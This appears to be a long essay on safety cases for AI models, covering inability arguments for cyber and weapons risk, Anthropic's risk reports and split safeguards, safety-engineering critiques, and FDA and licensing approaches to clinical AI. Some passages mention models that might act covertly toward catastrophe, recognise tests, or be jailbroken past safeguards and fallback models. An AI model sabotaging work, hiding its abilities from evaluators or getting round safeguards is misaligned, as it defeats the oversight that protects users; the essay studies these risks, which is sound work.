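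Nobody could support a safety claim about every use of a model by going through the uses one at a time. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument that needs only two premises. The first is that every route to the disaster requires a particular capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. The second is that the model lacks this capability, however people set it up. If both are true, the model can't cause the disaster in any use, though the claim of inability is only as reliable as the attempts to elicit the capability.

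Goemans and colleagues make a safety argument of this kind about hacking. They start from the objective that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks they write *risk models*, each made up of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, a technically minded non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The risk counts as unacceptable if the AI model makes this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one level up as an attacker.

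Testers can't attack a real power grid, so the next step replaces the risk model with *proxy tasks*. These are mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The developer must provide evidence, from experts or experiments with people, that skill at the puzzles indicates skill at real attacks. Testers then run the model alone, run it with some human supervision, or give it to non-experts and compare their results with those of people working without it. If none of these setups reaches the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the model can't do serious harm in this way.

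Goemans and colleagues keep their list of risk models short by choosing the easiest ones. A model that cannot help with the least sophisticated harmful attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is reasonable for human attackers, but it assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. The freelance projects give reason for caution, because agents that could write working programs failed at them in very basic ways. A model might fail an apprentice-level puzzle because it uses its tools clumsily, yet still be useful for part of a more advanced attack.

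Novel attacks have no risk models to test, because nobody knows what the attacks would look like. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer can respond quickly. So even in a template built to cover all uses, tests support the claim only for kinds of attack that people already understand. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer's promise to monitor for other attacks is weaker for a model with public weights, since the developer can't withdraw the model.

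They also decline to set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, because nobody can yet reliably evaluate one for these systems. That seems right. Buhl and colleagues offer their one-in-ten-million figure only as an illustration, and a developer could not demonstrate a risk anywhere near that low by testing, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave about aircraft.

Other people may also later get more out of the model than the testers did. Buhl and colleagues' sketch adds margins to account for this. The developer assumes a year of progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus extra training with about 10 per cent of the computation used for the original training, and argues that the model would still be below the danger threshold. Once real progress has used up these margins, the developer must write a new safety case. The developer therefore only has to argue that the model cannot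 do the dangerous task now or soon, which is easier to defend than a claim that it never could. The size of the margin is still a forecast, though, and a sudden improvement in prompting or tools could use it up before anyone noticed.

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about this kind of misalignment in eight numbered claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about how the models tend to behave and whether the company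 would stop them in time. A list of limitations serves as the defeaters, and includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

In its system card for the September 2026 models, Anthropic has since rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A bad result in one narrow kind of test therefore lowered the company's confidence in its model in every use.

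### When the model turns out to be able

Inability arguments weaken as models improve. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability to show that current systems were safe. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic can therefore still argue inability for new weapons, but it needs a different argument for known ones.

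When a model is capable of harm, Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives to an inability argument. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the system from doing the harmful thing. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could do it but won't. A filter protects only the products that include it, and evidence that a model behaves well comes from particular prompts and situations. Unlike an inability argument, both arguments therefore require the developer to specify who uses the model, through which product and under what supervision, as the hospital did for its letters.

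It can also be unclear when the change has to happen. For Mythos 5.2, the November model, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the biology reports without the model's help, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agrees with Anthropic that the model is still below the threshold for new weapons, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. That is a fair complaint against any inability argument. If the developer hasn't set the failing score in advance, a reviewer can't tell how close the model came to it, and each new model can look like only a small step from the last.

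An inability argument also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. A model that could never help anyone build a weapon may still recommend ten times the right dose for a child. The argument addresses one kind of harm across all uses, while the hospital's safety case addresses many kinds of harm in a single use, so success with either provides very little of the evidence needed for the other.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

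Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that examining a model cannot settle most safety questions. They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. They think the best defences are outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail.

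Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they allow exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but removed it because a model can't tell whether the subject agreed. They added that many developers sensibly refuse all nude images anyway, since banning those gives up much less than banning emails would. They also say that studying models makes sense when the risk is that people will rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice, so the claim in their title doesn't conflict with testing a model on doses.

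The opposing view is that safety is sometimes a model property, because it sometimes makes sense to address a danger by changing the model itself. Other dangers are better addressed in the product or its surroundings, and developers have to find the best place for each. Stated this way, the two positions are fairly close. They differ over how often a model has enough information to recognise harm, and how much harmless work a developer must give up when it doesn't.

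Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that to be sure a model could not help bioterrorists, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 did block a lot of harmless biology, which supports their prediction. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut those blocks by about 85 per cent while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could therefore remove most of the blocks and keep the ones it cared about most. The example doesn't show whether the remaining blocks would stop a determined attacker.

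The blog post *systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* calls a language model unsafe if its developer releases it without indicating what people can safely use it for, because there is then no standard for it to fail. The post compares the model with a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, so a tester can find that it fails. A commenter objects that a rod in a car is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard. That is true, but without a standard the driver has no good reason to trust the rod. Similarly, the hospital's adviser may well be good enough at doses, but the hospital has no good reason to trust it with them because nobody has defined "good enough".

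Engineers who work on system safety treat safety as a property of the whole system. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a car whose brakes and self-driving software interact, so checking each part separately can't establish that the car is safe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. *Downstream* work means assessing a product in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home touches frail people who may move suddenly, so its makers limit its force. In a factory, the same robot mostly endangers maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. *Upstream* work means assessing a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, to find out whether it could help to build a weapon or escape human control.

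McDermid and colleagues want downstream engineers and upstream testers to learn from each other, and show how far apart the two groups are. The engineers may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while the testers have reported that tens of per cent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues decline to call that success rate unacceptable, because whether it is depends on where people use the model. If the model only helps a pharmacist to reword leaflets, a successful attack may do no harm.

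### A complaint from safety engineers

Feakins and two colleagues published their critique of frontier safety cases in March 2026. One of them, Habli, had also worked on the upstream and downstream paper. The three think AI researchers have borrowed the name and diagrams of safety cases but left out most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system, while AI researchers have mostly argued from tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues say people accept an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that flying without a crash in testing is only part of the evidence for that.

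They also find structural faults. Goemans and colleagues' template links evidence about monitoring to the claim that the system poses no risk from novel attacks, with no argument in between. The missing step matters because good monitoring shows only that the developer would probably notice a new kind of attack, not that there won't be one. An explicit argument would have made this gap obvious.

Another complaint is that some frontier safety cases consider only harms above a threshold, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. A safety engineer would list the fault first and then ask how much harm it could do in each setting. This order is much more useful for a hospital, because no single wrong dose would reach the threshold.

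The earlier papers already address part of this. Buhl and colleagues mention that some safety cases begin before development and continue throughout a system's life. Goemans and colleagues say they chose to focus on the release decision and expect other safety cases to cover training. They also describe their template as a proof of concept in which some claims could turn out to be false. These are reasonable defences for two exploratory papers, but not for a company that relies on the same pattern for a real release.

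Greenblatt, who also studied password-locked models, raises a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People trying to prove a system safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development, and that engineers have long warned against "paper safety", writing documents only to confirm a decision. They describe good practice but don't explain how an outsider would tell a good safety case from a well-written bad one.

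Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case. It covers the danger of weapons and the danger of models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and supports each claim with evidence from development, release and later monitoring. The evidence comes from existing research rather than from one real model, so the sketch illustrates the method but does not show that using it would make conclusions more reliable.

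Their emphasis on development does matter when a model moves from one use to another, because measures taken at some stages cover more uses than others. Another paper titled *Position*, on limiting what models can do, sorts these measures into three layers: the training data, the weights, and the safeguards around the finished system. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, every product built on the model starts without it, whereas a filter on one chatbot protects only that chatbot. The paper argues that each layer fails in its own way when used alone, and recommends combining them. For example, a company that later fine-tunes the model on biology could restore what the developer removed.

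### Components assured under stated assumptions

Car makers can reuse safety evidence across products. A supplier of motors or computer chips often doesn't know which car its part will end up in. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, lets the supplier assess the part as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down assumptions about the car and shows that the part is safe if they hold. Each car maker that buys the part then has to show that the assumptions hold in its own design. If one doesn't, the car maker changes the design or does the missing analysis.

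McDermid and colleagues report from experience that analysing safety across several possible uses is difficult even for a motor. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could be fitted to a car in several ways, such as with one at each wheel, with one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or with motors for the rear wheels only. A failure presumably affects the steering differently in each case, so the supplier had to analyse them all, which was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model can be used in far more ways than a motor.

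Some assumptions would still be easy to write and check. A supplier of the letter-reading system could state that its evidence holds for a particular version of the model, with particular instructions and no access to other tools. It could require that a clinician sees every answer before anyone acts on it, and that the letters are typed, in English and under 2,000 words. A hospital can confirm all of these by checking its own set-up, as long as the supplier doesn't change the model without telling the hospital.

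The most important assumption, that the new letters resemble the old ones in every way that affects the answers, is much harder to check. Suppose the neighbouring hospital finds no misses in 30 of its own letters that record an allergy. Those letters alone limit the miss rate to about 9.5 per cent. Adding the original 100 lowers the limit to 2.3 per cent, but the hospital can add them only if both sets come from the same population. The tumour-detection models that lost 20 points at a new hospital are a reason not to assume this, even when the task has not changed.

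A safety argument for an open-ended product such as a chatbot can't assume that users will ask questions like those in the test, because that is false from the day the product launches. A supplier could still make a narrow promise about one kind of output, for example that the model refuses certain requests at a stated rate when a stated filter is on. That promise would resemble a motor's specification, though people don't usually try many different ways to make a motor fail.

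McDermid and colleagues suggest that an upstream tester could instead pass on general ways in which models fail, such as distribution shift, and let downstream engineers work out what each would mean for their product. Engineers in the chemical industry use a similar method called HAZOP. They go through a design with a list of prompts, such as "omission" and "too much", and consider what would happen if each one occurred. For a dosing adviser, omission could be a missing warning about kidney disease, and too much could be a tenfold overdose. The adviser might also give a dose when it should have requested the patient's weight, which would be "commission" in HAZOP.

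Checking a new product for faults found by a narrow test seems the most promising way to reuse that test. A guarantee carries over only if all its assumptions do, but a known fault is worth checking for even if nobody is sure it will appear. If the letter test had shown that the model misreads abbreviations, the hospital would still need its own test of doses, but the pharmacist running it would know to include "mcg" and "mg".

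McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case, with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, its adaptation to one purpose, the product around it and the ethics of using it. A supplier could maintain the argument for the model, and each hospital could maintain the rest. This division would save work only if the people writing the later arguments could see the assumptions in the earlier ones and learn at once when those assumptions changed.

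### The same weights under two sets of rules

For at least some dangers, Anthropic chooses a model's safeguards according to its intended use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same weights, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for it through one verification programme for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity.

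Anthropic's practice of checking who is asking fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument quite well. The model can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack when both ask the same question, so the check provides the missing context. Anthropic also needs facts about the model, because it would have no reason to restrict anyone if the weights couldn't help an attacker.

The arrangement affects what each test is evidence for. In the system card for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it chose which version to test based on the question and named that version each time. It tested Mythos to learn what the weights can do and Fable to learn what the public would get. But the card describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards in one place and none in another, and anyone writing a safety case for Mythos would need to know which is correct.

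The two versions don't perform equally even on harmless work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with hacking (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, citing Anthropic's table). When the safeguards trigger, they can pass the request to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that fallback, so an evaluator who examined only the main model would have missed them all.

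A hospital that bought Fable would face the same complication, because questions about overdoses belong to toxicology, one of the subjects that Fable 5's safeguards still barred in August. If the safeguards stopped some of the adviser's questions or sent them to another model, the hospital would have to include those questions in its test and keep the safeguards switched on. A result from Mythos would not be enough, even though the two models have identical weights.

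A release that relies on safeguards can also fail when they do. The previous summer, the US government imposed export controls that affected Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the safeguards. Both models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close an account long before the hundredth attempt. The classifier's protection therefore depends on the monitoring around it, and the same classifier would protect much less in a product that nobody monitored.

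Anthropic also lets more people benefit from the stronger version by narrowing the product instead of vetting each user. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. These customers can use Mythos's skill at finding flaws without direct access to the model. The defined use, limited inputs and human review partly replace the safeguards and verification used elsewhere.

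All these rules concern misuse. A hospital that passed the life-sciences check would get a model that answers more biology questions, but no new evidence that the doses it recommends are right. The hospital would still have to write its own safety case for the adviser, starting with a list of the ways a dose can go wrong.

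## Medical devices: approving a product, a model or a practitioner

A company that wanted to sell a dosing adviser to American hospitals would probably need the FDA's permission as well. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a line quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It considers the job the software does. The same general-purpose model could therefore be used in a dosing adviser that needs the FDA's permission and in a complaints program that doesn't.

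### Permission for one use

The maker of a medical device states what it is for, who will use it and on which patients. Most AI devices then go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety. If no equivalent exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo procedure instead. In both cases the FDA authorizes a product for a specific purpose. A company with a cleared program for spotting strokes on brain scans would normally need a new submission to sell it for finding tumours.

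This suited the AI tools of the past decade well. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) counts more than 1,000 FDA-cleared AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that the FDA modelled its approach to software on how it assesses hardware such as pacemakers, and that this approach works best when testers can measure performance on a finite set of tasks.

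A product built on a language model can get through the same procedure if its maker keeps it narrow enough. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. Testers can check a fixed protocol rule by rule, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the conversation gives it the right facts. Clearance would be much harder to get for a dosing adviser that works out its own answers.

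### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is not guidance and changes no policy. It leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal rules may be years away. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and published its main guidance years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

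The FDA wants a new approach because testing a representative sample of inputs, as testers do with ordinary software, may be impractical for a generative device that accepts too many kinds of input. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes this reasoning and the agency's view that testers should examine the final device as users will meet it, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Two companies that build dosing advisers on the same foundation model would each have to test their own adviser, with its instructions, drug database and filters in place.

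The FDA would first place each function of the device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. From least to most independent, a function can give information, such as a heart disease risk score, direct somebody to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the FDA puts advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting insulin high. A device that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

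The first axis matters for the allergy check because its safety case depended on doctors, who caught nine in ten missed allergies by asking the patient. The more independently a device acts, the less of that protection remains. The FDA would also judge a function by its substance, so a recommended dose would still be a recommendation even with "talk to your doctor" added. Because a chat that starts with general facts can end with instructions, assessors would consider how whole conversations are likely to go.

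The grid is meant to determine how much evidence a maker needs, but the FDA has not said how much each part of the grid requires. Covington adds that it is unclear how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device risk.

### An exam for the device

The evidence would come from the competency assessment loosely modelled on doctors' training. It would start with benchmarking, in which testers put large numbers of prepared cases to the finished device. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, and makers would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. For the dosing adviser, the tests might look like this:

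| Group | What the FDA would have testers examine | A possible test of the dosing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, knowing when to defer | Leave out the patient's weight and see whether it asks |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Ask about a patient with failing kidneys |
| Generalizability | Steady results across repeats, rewordings and groups of patients | Put the same question in five different ways |
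| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing tool errors, checking with people before irreversible steps | Make the drug database fail halfway through an order |

"Generalizability" here means only that a device gives consistent doses across different wordings of a question and different groups of patients. Passing the test would provide no direct evidence about how well the device does any other job.

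Makers would set their methods and pass marks in advance, and graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA says the same would apply if the grader were a language model. Even an independent AI grader could overrate newer models, as AI judges did with the freelance projects. Innolitics recommends validating such a grader on a sample that people have also graded.

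It is less clear where the pass marks should come from. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, complains that the FDA doesn't explain how makers should derive them for a device whose outputs vary, and thinks this question arguably should have come first. Where there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The median clinician is the easier standard. If that clinician gets 2 per cent of doses wrong, a device with the same error rate is just as good, but a comparison with the panel's consensus would count each wrong dose as an error.

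### Five ways to confirm the result

The FDA accepts that a benchmark may not show how a device will perform in real care, so it would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

| Form | What happens | What it could miss in a dosing adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers real inputs from past patients | What doctors would do with the answers |
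| Shadow deployment | The device runs during care, but its outputs stay hidden from staff | The same, and how doctors would reply to its questions |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present prepared cases | Details that real people forget or misreport |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases | Errors that the clinicians overlook too |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow the device's use from the start, sometimes with random assignment | Rare errors, unless the study is very large |

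The first two forms could not have found the main problem in the Oxford study of people with symptoms, where the models did well alone but their users did no better than the control group. In shadow deployment nobody reads the output, so nobody can misunderstand it. The FDA says some devices might not need a prospective study. That seems reasonable for the allergy check, which takes a letter and gives one word. A device that depends on what a person types, or that gives advice somebody has to interpret, needs at least one form of confirmation that involves people similar to its eventual users.

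### Less certainty before sale, more checking after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 1 in 100 of the adviser's answers is dangerous. A test of 300 random cases has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one dangerous answer, but a test of 100 has only a 63 per cent chance. If the FDA accepted the smaller test, and clinicians then reviewed 100 random answers each week after launch, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a dangerous answer within three weeks. By then, an adviser that answers 10,000 questions a week would have given about 300 dangerous answers.

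If doctors catch nearly all such answers, a maker might accept them in return for an earlier launch. That trade-off would be very bad for a device that acts alone on stroke patients. The FDA's grid could help separate these cases, though the agency has not yet said it would use the grid this way.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch measures one version of a model on one group of patients, and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. Both points are consistent with the evidence on distribution shift. But Innolitics sells help with building the tests, and it acknowledges that the trade would save companies money. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already says data collected after launch can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this.

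### A file on the model

The maker of a dosing adviser may know little about the model inside it, because the model's developer may not reveal what data it trained on or where the model tends to fail. The FDA has suggested addressing this through its existing system of master files, in which a supplier gives the agency confidential information about a component. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a foundation model's file could describe its architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks and the developer's commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the confidential information in it.

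The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Device makers would use the file much as car makers use a supplier's evidence about a motor, which limits the file to what model-level evidence can reasonably support. The record of known faults would probably be the most useful part, because an FDA reviewer could ask every maker of a product built on the model to test for them.

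Developers would submit these files voluntarily, and the FDA says they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks they might do it to attract customers who need FDA clearance. A developer that sells mainly to programmers and office workers may not think those customers are worth the effort.

Updates are a harder problem, because the model's developer can change it after the device has been cleared. The FDA suggests treating the original assessment as a baseline and repeating it after each change. Detecting a doubling of the adviser's error rate from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 2,300 questions for each version, by the same calculation as for the dosing trial, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions. Makers can already get some changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Hall Render points out that the maker must specify the changes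 in such a plan, which is difficult when another company decides what to change and when.

### Licensing the software like a clinician

Some doctors and lawyers think the FDA's system for devices is the wrong starting point for software with so many uses. In November 2025 Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing such software much as American states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Under the proposal, set out in a table reproduced by Penn LDI, the AI would take an exam on defined competencies and then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a doctor does during residency. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or withdraw the licence.

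The supervising clinician and the institution would be legally liable when the AI held a restricted licence or performed riskier functions, and the developer would become liable as the AI worked more independently.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a related proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, to license AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They see such AI as a way to ease the shortage of doctors, according to a summary by Hodges (2026), *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence might allow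 the AI to take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, also proposes licences for clinical AI, divided by role and by the seriousness of the condition. Doctors' licensing boards exist largely to restrict what practitioners may do and who may practise, but the bill's licensing board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricted what AI may do or limited entry to the market.

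### Whether the exam means the same thing

Anyone who models AI evaluation on medical training assumes that a sample of exam questions reveals broad competence. This is plausible for a human candidate, because someone who can answer hard questions about the heart has almost always spent years studying medicine in general, under teachers who would have noticed a serious gap in their knowledge.

A machine may pass an exam without being broadly competent. Suppose half of the candidates are broadly competent and 95 per cent of these pass. If 30 per cent of the others also pass, a pass raises the probability of broad competence from 50 to 76 per cent. If 90 per cent of the others pass, perhaps because they have seen similar questions in training, the probability rises only to 51 per cent. A pass is then very little evidence of broad competence, even though the exam and the pass mark are the same.

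On existing evidence, language models are closer to the second case than the first, at least for exams of this type. Their scores on US licensing questions poorly predicted both their accuracy on real hospital notes and how well people did with their help. That evidence comes from older models, and an exam would probably still screen out weak candidates. But the best current models would probably all beat the median human candidate, so the exam could hardly distinguish between them.

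Both proposals answer this well by making the exam only the first stage. The supervised period tests the AI on real patients in the setting where it will work, and the licence covers only a defined scope. Most of the evidence would therefore come from a scoped evaluation, despite the comparison with a doctor. Bergman also tells hospitals that local validation is "nonnegotiable", and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting sepsis, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

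The exam still matters for conditions too rare to turn up reliably under supervision. If an illness affects 1 in 5,000 of the clinic's patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,000 supervised patients is about 18 per cent. For that illness, the board would have to rely on exam questions and the assumption that competence with common illnesses extends to rare ones. Boards make the same assumption when they license doctors, but a licensed model's blind spot would endanger patients in every clinic that used it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

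It is also unclear what the licence would apply to. Developers may replace a model within months, so a one-year licence could easily outlast the version that was tested. The regulator would have to repeat at least part of the process for each update, much as the FDA has suggested for devices.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the first proposal a "clever thought experiment" in their accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, and were broadly sympathetic to it. They agree that licensing is more flexible than current regulation, and that language models make mistakes comparable to human lapses in knowledge or judgment. They think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools. Their main objection is that somebody has to examine a model's own potential for harm before anyone uses it, which will probably still require a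 central regulator. They also doubt whether medical boards could develop the necessary expertise, and say it is unclear who would be responsible if the AI's decision harmed a patient.

### What the public comments asked for

The FDA took comments on its paper until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, developers of foundation models and health systems, objected to the paper's language of competence. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the agency to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions of use, without implying that a system has any general, human-like ability. This industry position is the more cautious reading of what a test can show.

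The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The Chamber's examples of specific tasks include gathering information about a patient, developing an assessment and recognising when to escalate, which are nearly as broad as the FDA's ten elements. The biggest change would be in what a company could claim afterwards. It could say that its device had gathered information reliably from adults with chest pain, but not that it was competent in cardiology.

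The Chamber supports using the two axes as a guide to risk, but not as a new legal classification. It asks for worked examples and warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also objects to treating a device as riskier just because patients use it, since a tool that prepares someone for their next appointment is very different from one that tells them to change their medication today.

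Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, had opposed universal requirements to monitor AI devices after launch in its comments on an earlier FDA request, preferring to rely on existing quality rules. If AdvaMed's members keep to that position, the FDA can't expect them to welcome both halves of its proposed trade. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its procedures, while AdvaMed thought the agency's powers were already sufficient.

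Groups representing hospitals and other providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. That is probably true of the product, but only the hospital can see its own patients and how its staff use the device's answers. A maker could not have discovered from its own tests that doctors at one hospital had stopped asking patients about allergies.

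In its response to the FDA, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk, according to an AMA press release. In June its members had adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted for the same meeting, went further and called for the association to draft legislation that would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Some AI companies, by contrast, are lobbying for a single national licence so that they don't need approval from each state, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

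### One task in Utah

Utah has already let an AI do one part of a doctor's job. In January 2026 the state signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days without a doctor deciding each case. A licensed clinician must have already prescribed the drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic limited the programme to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it had no plans to intervene.

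The scope is narrow, but at least some of the evidence came from a different use. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that Doctronic gave the state data on 500 urgent care cases, in which its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time, or in all but four cases. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement in urgent care is probably below 1.8 per cent.

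In urgent care, a patient arrives with a new problem and the system proposes a treatment. In a prescription renewal, someone has already chosen the treatment, and the system has to notice whether anything has changed, such as a pregnancy, a new drug or a worse kidney test result. Both jobs require knowledge of drugs, so the urgent care result is some evidence of ability, but it is very weak evidence that the system will catch the few renewal requests it should refuse.

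Even a similar comparison on renewals could be misleading. If 99 in 100 requests are safe, a program that approved every request would agree with a perfect doctor 99 per cent of the time and catch none of the unsafe ones. The state would need to know how many unsafe requests the test included and how many of those the system refused.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter about the pilot, and the board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state replied the next day. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and compared the benefits with the information clinicians usually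 have when they renew a prescription.

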